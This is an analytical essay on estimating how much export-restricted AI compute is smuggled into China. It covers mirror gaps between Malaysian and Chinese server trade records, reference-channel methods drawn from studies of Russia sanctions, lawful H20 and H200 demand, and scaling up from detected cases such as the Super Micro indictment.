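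The argument that importers declare AI hardware truthfully became weaker in October 2025. Trivium China's *Beijing stops foreign chips at the border* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report that Chinese customs had stepped up inspections of foreign chips, at first to make sure Chinese AI firms weren't ordering chips such as the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Importers then had a reason to hide AI hardware from Chinese customs as well. A shipment missing from both export and import records adds nothing to the gap between them, so the gap could have shrunk from late 2025 even if smuggling did not.

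### Converting dollars into H100e

Customs records give the value of a shipment, so an analyst needs a price per chip or server to estimate compute. Two known cases provide prices. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,400 each, to Chinese universities and research institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The 30 servers in the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) were worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. Neither report gives the chip model for these figures, so the analyst also has to assume which chips the money bought.

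| Price | Assumed hardware | Number in $3.2 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $407,000 per server | Eight H100s per server | 7,900 servers | 63,000 |
| $30,400 per chip | Each chip equals one H100 | 105,000 chips | 105,000 |
| $407,000 per server | Eight Blackwell chips per server, at 2.5 H100e each | 7,900 servers | 157,000 |

The price per chip probably gives too high a count for H100 servers, because a server's price also covers processors, memory and networking equipment. The range could be even wider if exporters declared false values or the declared price included a smuggler's markup.

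If the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers, it accounts for 10% to 24% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025. The gap is consistent with that estimate because it covers only one route, and only goods declared to Chinese customs as servers from Malaysia. But it is only weak evidence for the estimate, because a much lower total would also be consistent with 100,000 H100e passing through Malaysia.

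### Innocent explanations

Freight and insurance can explain almost none of the gap. China's figure includes them and Malaysia's does not, but to close the gap they would have to cost more than five times as much as the goods. AI servers are expensive for their weight, so freight probably adds only a few percent. Even at 10%, it would add only $60 million to Malaysia's $600 million.

Timing isn't a plausible explanation for the gap either. A server that left Malaysia in late December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's figure for the two years. For such shipments to explain the gap, exporters would have had to send $3.2 billion of servers in the last days of 2023, more than five times what Malaysia recorded for the next two years. Delays at the end of 2025 would have narrowed the gap, since those servers would appear only in Malaysia's figure. Timing does make monthly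 gaps hard to interpret. In data from the Federal Reserve (2026), the world's AI-related imports fell 17% from January to February 2022, and a two-week delay around a change that large can look like missing goods.

#### Product codes

No six-digit code covers only AI servers. Heading 8471 includes laptops, desktop computers, ordinary servers and AI servers. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators (chips mounted on boards) under 8473.30, which covers computer parts in general. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses 8471.80 for servers. If an honest exporter in Malaysia chooses one of these codes and the Chinese buyer chooses another, China's records will show an import of servers with no matching export.

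An analyst can test this by widening the category. If Malaysia's exports to China under all of heading 8471, plus computer parts, come close to China's imports of the same goods, the missing servers were probably in the Malaysian data under another code. But a match doesn't show that the exporters were honest. The papers for the servers at the Malaysian airport listed them as electric components, and a broad enough category would have included those too. A wider category also contains more laptops, which makes a few billion dollars of servers harder to detect.

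Prices are a better test of what the servers were. An ordinary server costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, while an AI server costs hundreds of thousands. China's declarations include quantities, so dividing value by quantity would show whether the $3.8 billion was mainly AI hardware. A low average price would be strong evidence against smuggling as the main explanation, though a few AI servers could still have been smuggled among many cheaper machines.

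Trade codes for chips miss most AI chips, which cross borders inside servers or on boards. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States imports around $50 billion of chips a year, net of exports, inside other goods. The code for processors, 8542.31, also covers processors used in phones and cars, so the $52.5 billion of imports that OEC reports for China under that code in 2023 is a very poor measure of its AI chip imports.

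National codes can be more precise. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to sort the ten-digit codes in US trade data by whether the goods are used to build and run AI infrastructure, and found that such goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. This method works for one country's records, but Malaysian and Chinese codes share only their first six digits, so a mirror comparison between the two countries can't be more detailed than the six-digit level.

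#### Origin and last port

Import statistics usually record goods as coming from the country that made them, while export statistics list the last destination the exporter knows of. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to China. Malaysia records exports to Singapore, and China records imports from Malaysia. This creates a positive gap between Malaysia and China, although every declaration is true. Routing the servers through Hong Kong would have the same effect. So many goods pass through Hong Kong that OEC lists it as the largest importer of processors in 2023.

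This explanation could account for the whole $3.2 billion. To test it, an analyst would check Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong, and the value of Malaysian servers that those two places recorded sending on to China. If that value is very small, this explanation cannot account for the gap. If it is billions of dollars, the gap would no longer be evidence of false declarations, though some of the servers might still contain restricted chips. US controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending an H100 server there without a licence is also unlawful.

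The origin rule also makes it harder to explain the gap by smuggling. If a manufacturer builds a server in Taiwan and a smuggler moves it through Malaysia, a correct Chinese declaration lists Taiwan as the origin, so the server adds nothing to China's imports from Malaysia or to the gap. Smuggled servers can make up the gap only if manufacturers assembled them in Malaysia or someone declared Malaysia as the origin, by mistake or on purpose. Mistakes of this kind are common, and Fisman and Wei found enough of them to turn their average gap negative. Still, some of the best-known cases of diversion may be missing from the $3.2 billion.

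Countries also normally leave goods in transit out of their export statistics. A server that spends a few days in an airport's free trade zone may never count as a Malaysian import or export. If the Chinese buyer then names Malaysia as the source, the gap between the two countries' records grows even if nobody has lied to Malaysian statisticians. That does little to show that the shipment itself was legitimate, because customs officers found the 30 seized servers in such a zone.

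#### Lawful assembly in Malaysia

Malaysia has a server industry. According to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a line for motherboards in 2024. The American company Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there by the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Even if each rack held only one server, priced like the seized ones, a month's output would be worth $2 billion. Malaysian factories could therefore have made everything that China recorded. Many of the machines could have been lawful exports, either ordinary servers or servers with chips that US rules allowed at the time.

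Lawful assembly explains why China would import servers from Malaysia, but it doesn't explain why Malaysia failed to record the exports. A factory with a lawful order has no obvious reason to hide it. Lawful assembly can account for the gap only in combination with sales through a third country or mismatched codes.

A recent pause in shipments may help show whether many of the servers China records importing from Malaysia are AI servers. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US rule of 19 November 2026. The pause doesn't affect ordinary servers. If China's recorded imports from Malaysia fall sharply in early 2027, they probably included many AI servers. If they stay the same, most were probably ordinary servers, unless traders are selling AI servers from stock.

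Freight and timing don't explain more than $3 billion of the gap, and the two national totals alone can't show how much of that comes from codes and third countries. Smuggling is a good explanation because it would produce a gap in this direction, and because customs officers have caught exporters in Malaysia making the kind of false declaration that would cause it. The evidence is consistent with smuggling, but the $3.2 billion could overstate or understate the amount smuggled through Malaysia. Innocent trade may explain part of it, and it omits servers that smugglers hid from both countries or declared as Taiwanese.

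### Filling in missing entries

Trade data also have gaps where a country reports late or not at all. Researchers who need a complete table often use BACI, a database that the French research institute CEPII builds from the Comtrade figures. CEPII first estimates how much freight and insurance add to each import figure and subtracts that amount. It then scores each country's reliability by how far its reports tend to differ from those of its partners. Finally, it averages the two reports, giving more weight to the more reliable country. If only one country has reported, CEPII uses that country's figure.

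In simplified form, with X for exports, M for imports, c for the freight share and w for the weight on the exporter, the reconciled value is:

V = w × X + (1 − w) × M ÷ (1 + c)

For the Malaysian servers, equal weights and a freight share of 5% would combine Malaysia's $0.6 billion and China's $3.8 billion into a single figure of about $2.1 billion. This is a sensible compromise if both countries made honest errors. If exporters hid their shipments, however, the true value is nearer to $3.6 billion, and averaging removes the gap that would have been evidence of it. BACI is useful for describing world trade, as OEC does, but finding mirror gaps requires the two countries' separate reports.

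When neither country has reported, analysts can predict the flow with a gravity model. The name comes from Newton's law, because the model assumes that trade rises with the size of two economies and falls with the distance between them:

trade = k × (size of exporter)^a × (size of importer)^b ÷ (distance)^d

The analyst estimates k, a, b and d from pairs of countries with good records, then applies them to pairs without. The estimate of d is usually close to 1, so doubling the distance roughly halves the trade.

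Analysts traditionally estimate the model in logarithms, which excludes pairs with no trade because zero has no logarithm. Some drop these pairs, but this makes trade look more common than it is. Others add one dollar to every value, which is arbitrary and can change the results. Fisman and Wei got virtually identical results when they did this in their own regression, but the zeros added only about 2% to their sample. Since 2006 many economists have followed João Santos Silva and Silvana Tenreyro in using a Poisson regression, which can include the zeros because it predicts trade itself rather than its logarithm.

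No statistical method can show whether a particular zero means that nobody traded, that nobody reported the trade, or that a smuggler lied. A gravity model is also the wrong tool for estimating illegal trade, because it is fitted to recorded and mostly lawful trade. For AI chips, it would predict roughly what China would buy if there were no controls. Smuggling could be far below that figure, or above it on a route that smugglers choose because it is poorly policed.

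For AI hardware, the most important apparent omission is Taiwan, where Nvidia has most of its chips made. Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and Comtrade doesn't list it by name. In practice, the figures reported under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" are Taiwan's own import and export data. Other countries' trade with Taiwan appears under the same label, as it does in BACI. An analyst who knows this can calculate a mirror gap for the first trip most Nvidia chips make, but one who searches for Taiwan by name may wrongly conclude that the data is missing.

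Taiwan also publishes monthly statistics. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts GPU shipments at $2.74 billion in April 2025, almost as much as the entire two-year gap with China. Supply was large enough for smuggling on that scale, but the figures suggest that most of the hardware either stayed in Malaysia, where companies were building many data centres, or left by routes that the gap doesn't capture.

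### Epoch AI's chip imports database

In October 2026 Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI released a database that estimates where AI chips have gone, using customs records from around the world and data on domestic production. The main result, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, uses the same data to put the US share at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the compute, because its chips were less powerful on average.

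Customs records show well where large quantities of hardware arrive. They are also independent of the revenue figures and company statements that Epoch AI uses to estimate chip ownership, so a large disagreement between the two sources would mean that one of them is wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, or about 9% with the median estimate of smuggled chips included. The 9% figure is close to the 10% in the imports database, but the comparison is loose because the database counts chips by location and runs to June 2026, while the ownership estimates include chips that Chinese companies keep abroad.

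Any database of this kind can double-count goods that are re-exported. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is recorded as an import twice. To count it once, an analyst has to subtract Malaysia's exports from its imports, but smugglers have reason to falsify those export records. If Malaysia's export records omit $3.2 billion of servers and China's import records include them, the same hardware is still counted in both countries after the subtraction. Lawful trade can also be double-counted. Waugh describes Mexico as a key market for both US imports and US exports of AI-related goods, so some components may cross that border more than once.

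Customs records also don't show who uses a chip after it arrives. Chips shipped to a data centre in Johor are recorded as Malaysian imports even if the data centre rents all its compute to a Chinese company.

Shipment-level records, which list individual consignments and sometimes name the companies, can supply some of the missing detail. C4ADS (2026) used such records to identify 50 suspicious shipments of Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some entries gave no weight, freight or insurance, and some had suspiciously round values. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and considers its figures almost certainly too low. The $13.4 million is about 0.4% of the gap between Malaysia's and China's trade records. Shipment-level records are far better for finding a particular company than for estimating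 the total amount moved.

### Do mirror gaps overstate illicit trade?

Much of the criticism of mirror gaps comes from a debate about developing countries. Global Financial Integrity, a think tank in Washington, used mirror gaps to estimate that false invoices moved hundreds of billions of dollars a year out of poorer countries. Critics such as the economist Volker Nitsch replied that ordinary differences in record-keeping could produce much of that total. Zambia, for example, used to record about half of its copper exports as going to Switzerland, because Swiss traders bought the copper. Most of it went straight to other countries without passing through Swiss customs, so the huge gap between the two countries' records didn't show that copper had gone missing.

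Critics also objected to adding up the gaps in one direction and ignoring those in the other. If an analyst compares 100 products for which nobody has cheated, and the recording errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $10 million, the expected sum of the gaps is zero. But if the analyst counts only the positive gaps, the expected total is about $400 million of "illicit trade". Searching many pairs of countries and publishing the largest gap can also make recording errors look like illicit trade. This is less of a worry for Malaysia, because it was suspected of being a route to China well before September 2026.

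Defenders of mirror gaps answer that the method also misses illicit trade. If the buyer and seller agree on the same false price or product code, their declarations match and no gap appears. If a smuggler hides the goods from both customs offices, neither record exists. A false declaration can also cancel out an innocent error in the other direction. The defenders are right, but this doesn't make any particular total reliable, because the error could go either way.

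Fisman and Wei's approach is better because it tests whether the gap is larger where people have more reason to cheat. They used it again in a 2009 paper on antiques, which resemble AI chips more closely than the tariff case does because many countries restrict their export, while American importers could usually declare them openly. Fisman and Wei compared US import records with the exporting countries' own figures and found larger gaps for countries with more corruption. They then repeated the test with toys, which there is little reason to smuggle out of a country, and found no such pattern. Laptops could serve as a similar comparison for the Malaysian data. If China also recorded six times as many laptops from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded sending, the server gap would probably be due to differences in how the two countries record trade.

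## Using a recorded channel to stand in for an unrecorded one

If smugglers hide goods from both customs offices, there is no mirror gap to measure. An analyst may then use a reference channel, a recorded flow that stands in for a similar unrecorded one. Lawful chip sales to China are the obvious candidate for estimating unlawful ones.

### The argument from similarity

The reasoning has two premises:

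1. The recorded channel resembles the hidden one in its goods, route, buyers and incentives.
2. Those features determine how much a channel carries.

If a hidden channel carries the same kinds of goods to the same kinds of buyers as a recorded one, and these features determine volume, then the two channels carry about as much. Seized goods and court papers can show what smugglers carry and who buys it, at least for the smugglers who got caught. It is harder to show that these features determine volume. An analyst can test this on open trade by predicting one recorded channel's volume from the others. A poor prediction is a good reason to abandon the method, but an accurate one shows only that the features explain declared trade.

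Analysts borrow rates in the same way. Epoch AI, for example, based its guess at how much smuggling is detected partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A single recorded channel rarely matches on every feature, so the analyst can take a weighted average of several:

V = w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ + … + wₙ × Vₙ

V is the estimate for the hidden channel, V₁ to Vₙ are the volumes of the recorded channels, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The simplest rule gives each channel a weight in proportion to the number of features it shares with the hidden one. Statisticians have better rules, but they all need the same condition before the result transfers:

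E[V | X, hidden] = E[V | X, recorded]

E stands for the average and X for the measured features. Hidden and recorded channels with the same measured features must carry the same volume on average, which means that no unmeasured difference between them affects volume. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, applied to whole channels instead of single shipments. An unmeasured difference that does affect volume, such as the risk of prison, will bias the estimate, and reweighting the recorded channels can't correct it if none of them has that risk.

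### A worked match

Suppose an analyst suspects that smugglers are flying restricted AI servers from Thailand to China, and has records of two lawful routes. On route A, Chinese companies import 1,000 slightly weaker AI servers a year from Thailand at list price. On route B, Indian companies import 6,000 AI servers a year from Singapore and pay well above list price, as buyers of smuggled servers do.

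| Feature of the suspect route | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Goods: AI servers | Match | Match |
| Route: Thailand to China | Match | No match |
| Buyers: Chinese companies | Match | No match |
| Incentive: price well above list | No match | Match |
| Weight | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Servers a year | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The estimate is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 6,000 = 3,000 servers a year.

Suppose the analyst has no price data and so drops the incentive from the comparison. Route A still has three matches but route B has only one, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25 and the estimate falls by a quarter, to 2,250. If the analyst instead keeps the incentive and drops the route and the buyers, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The estimate then rises to about 4,300, even though the smuggling is the same in all three cases.

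Whatever the weights, the estimate must lie between 1,000 and 6,000. If fear of prosecution keeps the true figure at 200, the method can't produce it.

### Sanctioned goods on the way to Russia

The best-documented use of a reference channel concerns Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned many exports to Russia, and its exports to some of Russia's neighbours jumped. Some of that increase was probably innocent, as companies that had lost one market looked for others. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) separated the suspicious part by comparing monthly EU and UK exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move on to Russia with few checks.

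If exports of unsanctioned goods to Armenia rise from $100 million to $150 million, we would expect exports of sanctioned goods that also started at $100 million to reach $150 million. If they reach $195 million instead, they are 30% above the prediction. Economists call the full method a triple difference because it compares periods, types of goods and destinations. It includes other destinations in case the sanctioned products were selling better everywhere.

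This method requires less similarity than the server example does. The two groups of goods can have very different volumes, as long as they would have grown at the same rate without sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues checked this on data from January 2017 onwards and found no difference in trend before March 2022. After that, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose 25–45% more than exports of other goods. New supply routes appeared within two to four months. Exports of sanctioned goods from the three countries to Russia reached roughly 3.3 times the level expected from the growth of other goods.

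The share of lost trade that was replaced varied widely by product. Overall, the extra sanctioned exports to the three countries made up for less than 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia, but they made up for over 50% for more than 450 types of product and well over 100% for laptops. An analyst who applied the average to laptops would have underestimated the share by a factor of more than ten.

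Financing also affected rerouting, which was much smaller for goods whose sellers usually rely on letters of credit, in which banks guarantee payment and check the customers. Matching only on goods and route would miss this difference.

A reference channel that closely resembles the unrecorded one can include some of the same evasion. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, compared ten countries friendly to Russia with neutral ones. After the war began, the probability that a friendly country exported a given military product to Russia rose by 19.8 percentage points more than it did for neutral countries. For other goods, the difference was 12.3 points. An analyst who used those other goods as a baseline would attribute only the remaining 7.5 points to evasion. But many of them were also under sanctions, and Western companies may have rerouted even permitted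 goods to protect their reputations, so part of the 12.3 points is also the rerouting the analyst wants to measure.

Researchers can rarely check such estimates against the destination's own records, but *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs data. Relative to unsanctioned goods, imports of sanctioned goods fell by 62% from the countries that had banned them and rose by close to 150% from friendly countries. Total imports of the sanctioned goods fell by 27%, so third countries made up for about half of the loss. That share is far higher than the 10% Chupilkin and colleagues found, largely because they measured only Western exports through three small economies, while the Russian records cover imports from all countries, including China and Turkey.

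Economists still disagree about what those third countries were selling. Egorov and colleagues found that nearly all of the increase consisted of goods made elsewhere, particularly in the countries that had imposed sanctions. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, compared possible transit countries' imports of each product from the EU with their exports of it to Russia, and found only limited evidence of such roundabout trade. He gives more weight to suppliers such as China selling comparable goods. The Russian records are better evidence here because they list a country of origin for each shipment, while Ito had only product totals. He also left Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic out of his transit countries.

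Such estimates go out of date quickly. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the extra trade began to shrink in 2023, after the EU restricted transit through Russia. But in 2025, more of some high-priority goods flowed to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan than before, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

### What lawful purchases reveal about demand for chips

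The best recorded guide to demand for AI chips is what Chinese companies openly buy or try to buy. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence. Epoch AI estimates that these chips amounted to about 220,000 H100 equivalents. An H20 performs only about 15% as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the number of physical chips was closer to 1.5 million.

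The months after April 2025 allow a rough test. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips between April and July, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e. Lawful H20 sales had averaged $3.6 billion, or 44,000 H100e, per quarter over the previous five quarters. Using that average to estimate smuggling would match the compute figure almost exactly but overstate the dollar value more than threefold.

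The exact match is luck, since the newspaper's figure is rough and the even spread is an assumption. The disagreement between the two units is more informative than the match. Smuggled chips gave buyers far more arithmetic per dollar. But H100e leaves out memory, which the H20 has plenty of, so neither unit measures everything buyers pay for.

The same problem affects longer periods. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, gives a reported price of $27,000 for H200s offered to Chinese buyers. At that price, $18 billion would buy about 670,000 H100e, three times the compute in the H20s. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025, but does not confirm that estimate.

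There is some evidence that the two channels serve the same demand. According to Epoch AI, interest in grey-market chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the grey market recovered. But buyers also turned to smugglers in 2024, when H20s were freely available. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 159,000 H100e were smuggled that year, so some buyers evidently wanted chips that the lawful channel didn't offer.

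US export licences provide more recent data. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to China. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as slightly more, so six months of approvals exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled in by the end of 2025.

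| Measure of lawful demand | Chips |
|---|---|
| H20s imported, 2024 to April 2025 | About 1.5 million (220,000 H100e) |
| H200s that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered by January 2026 | Over 2 million |
| H200s and MI325Xs in licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| H200s and MI325Xs approved in the same months | 879,000 |
| H200s delivered by July 2026 | "Very few" |

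Only the H20 figure describes a large, actual flow of chips. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China yet, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, and in July another official said that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

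The applications probably overstate what the buyers needed. A company that expects a partial refusal has reason to ask for more than it needs, and it may apply to buy chips from two sellers while intending to buy from only one. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals for Nvidia to ship 75,000 chips to Tencent and for AMD to ship a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary. The same 75,000 figure appears for Alibaba, ByteDance and Didi, so it looks more like a ceiling than a measure of what each company needed.

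The approvals reflect US policy. IFP estimated that the January rule would permit between 787,000 and one million H200s, and the approved total falls within that range. The small number of deliveries does not show that demand was weak. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports.

Even if we discount these figures generously, they suggest that Chinese companies would buy hundreds of thousands more chips if they could. A shortage of customers is therefore unlikely to limit smuggling. The more likely limits are how many chips smugglers can obtain and how much risk they will accept, and sales data reveal little about either.

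### Why hidden buyers may be different

People often choose a hidden channel because the recorded one doesn't suit them. A military laboratory may expect to be refused a licence, and a developer may want Blackwell chips that no licence covers. The reason for hiding can then affect the volume, which violates the condition for matching the two channels.

Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, but its imports of critical components for weapons did not fall. Buyers of those components presumably had more money and more help from the state than the average importer. An analyst who used ordinary sanctioned goods as the reference channel would have predicted a shortage of the components that mattered most to the governments imposing the sanctions.

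An estimate that assumes the unrecorded flow of chips matches the recorded flow could be too low or too high. Determined buyers could make the unrecorded flow larger, while high prices could make it smaller. Epoch AI reports that resellers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

A recorded channel can arguably still limit a hidden one that it doesn't closely resemble. Buyers should not want more chips at a smuggler's price than at list price with no legal risk, so lawful demand is a ceiling on smuggling, provided the goods are the same. H20 sales of 220,000 H100e can't be a ceiling, because public allegations of smuggling already total nearly 300,000 H100e, much of it in more powerful chips. The licence applications for 3.4 million H200s are a better candidate, since the H200 is closer to what smugglers sell. But the difference between chips produced and chips traced already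 caps smuggled compute at 3.36 million H100e, so the applications don't narrow the range.

Import volumes can set a tighter limit. Traders could not reroute more Western goods through Armenia than Western exporters sent there, and those exporters had little reason to hide a sale that was lawful on paper. This limit holds whatever the traders' motives were, and it was useful because Armenia had previously bought so little. The equivalent limit for Malaysia is all the restricted hardware that enters the country, which is valid but very loose because Malaysian data centres lawfully import so much of it.

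For chips, the reply is correct but does not yet help much. Given the objection, analysts cannot derive a point estimate from H20 sales or licences, and the limits they can still derive are wider than the ones they already have.

### Searching for what resembles known cases

Similarity is more useful for finding individual transfers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a search of Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia chips inside large orders covering many products and vendors, often sold by regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The buyers of the 56 chips C4ADS counted were in at least six cities.

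The method requires reading many documents to find a few results. In an earlier search, C4ADS (2024) reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

C4ADS's 50 suspicious shipments also share features, chiefly a stop in a third country on the way to Hong Kong or mainland China. But the pattern may depend heavily on a few traders. Tom's Hardware reports that two companies dominated the Hong Kong imports, and that one of them traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million total includes that day's trade, almost two thirds of the total came from one company in one day.

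Inspectors could turn such features into a checklist, but it would also flag some innocent trade. Vietnam has facilities that test chips, so a shipment there from Taiwan can be routine. Procurement contracts show that someone in China bought a chip, but not when it entered the country. Importers could lawfully bring in A100s until October 2022, and dealers may still be reselling that stock. One example on C4ADS's list was a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards.

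Even a good checklist produces many false alarms when smuggling is rare. If 100 of 10,000 server shipments are diverted, and a checklist flags 60 of those and 2% of the lawful ones, it will flag 258 shipments, of which 23% are diverted. That is useful to an inspector, since a random search would find diversion in only 1% of shipments. But an estimator who counted every flag as smuggling would overstate the true number by a factor of about 2.6.

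The checklist also misses 40 diverted shipments, probably the ones least like the cases investigators learned from. Private companies, unlike state universities, don't have to publish tenders. Some public contracts are too vague to count, such as one at Minzu University of China for a "facial recognition server".

The largest case in the C4ADS investigation, Megaspeed, is very different from the small ones. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware as a known customer, over 300 times the value of the 50 shipments, and diversion remains unproven. C4ADS (2026) became suspicious because it could not establish who ultimately owned the company, which a customs declaration for a server would not normally reveal.

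## Scaling up from detected cases

Investigators who search for smuggled chips end up with a list of cases, and the simplest way to get from the list to a total is to divide. If customs officers know of 30 diverted servers and believe that one in ten ever comes to light, smugglers have diverted about 300. In general:

N = n ÷ p

The total amount diverted is N = n/p, where n is the amount found and p is the detection rate, the share of all unmonitored transfers that is ever detected. The formula needs no trade data or reference channel, but halving p doubles N, and nobody can observe p directly because that would require counting undetected transfers.

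### Detection and interception

The detection rate includes transfers that investigators discover years later. The interception rate, the share that officers stop on the way, is usually much lower. Suppose officers stop 1% of smuggled shipments at random and each smuggling ring sends 100 of them. A ring's chance of never losing a shipment is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of rings lose at least one. If every loss leads investigators to the ring's bank records and old orders, about 63% of the traffic eventually comes to light, even though 99% of it arrived. Epoch AI justifies a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit goods on the grounds that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals.

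Confusing the two rates can produce very large errors. Malaysian officials linked the 30 servers they intercepted in October 2026 to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, the Associated Press reported. In one of the others, in June, customs officers seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone. Those 102 servers never reached their buyers, so they add nothing to the compute smuggled into China. They could still help an analyst estimate how many got through:

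servers that got through = servers seized × (1 − i) ÷ i

Here i is the interception rate. About 10,100 similar servers got through if i is 1%, and about 920 if it is 10%. An analyst who mistakenly used a 25% detection rate instead would get about 300. Nobody knows the interception rate at Malaysian airports, so none of these figures is an estimate. Epoch AI avoids this problem because its list of cases excludes diversions known to have failed.

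### Epoch AI's case list

For its April 2026 study, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press reports about chips diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Case, as Epoch AI labels it | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
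| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | 2% |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5% |

The smallest case on the list involves a college student with six A100s. Two cases make up 89% of the list's total, so the quality of the list depends mostly on them.

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: a co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports the allegation that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 for customers in China. The amount that prosecutors explicitly say went to China is much smaller, about $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. At the case list's ratio of dollars to compute, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000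 H100e, a fifth of the compute listed for this case.

Epoch AI had good reason to choose a higher estimate, because prosecutors also allege that the buyer could neither store nor use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and reports officials' view that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space the servers required. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Epoch AI also assumes that half of the chips were B200s, at 2.5 H100e each. Without any B200s, the same 80,000 chips would be only 80,000 H100e.

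The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and his trial will not start before March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

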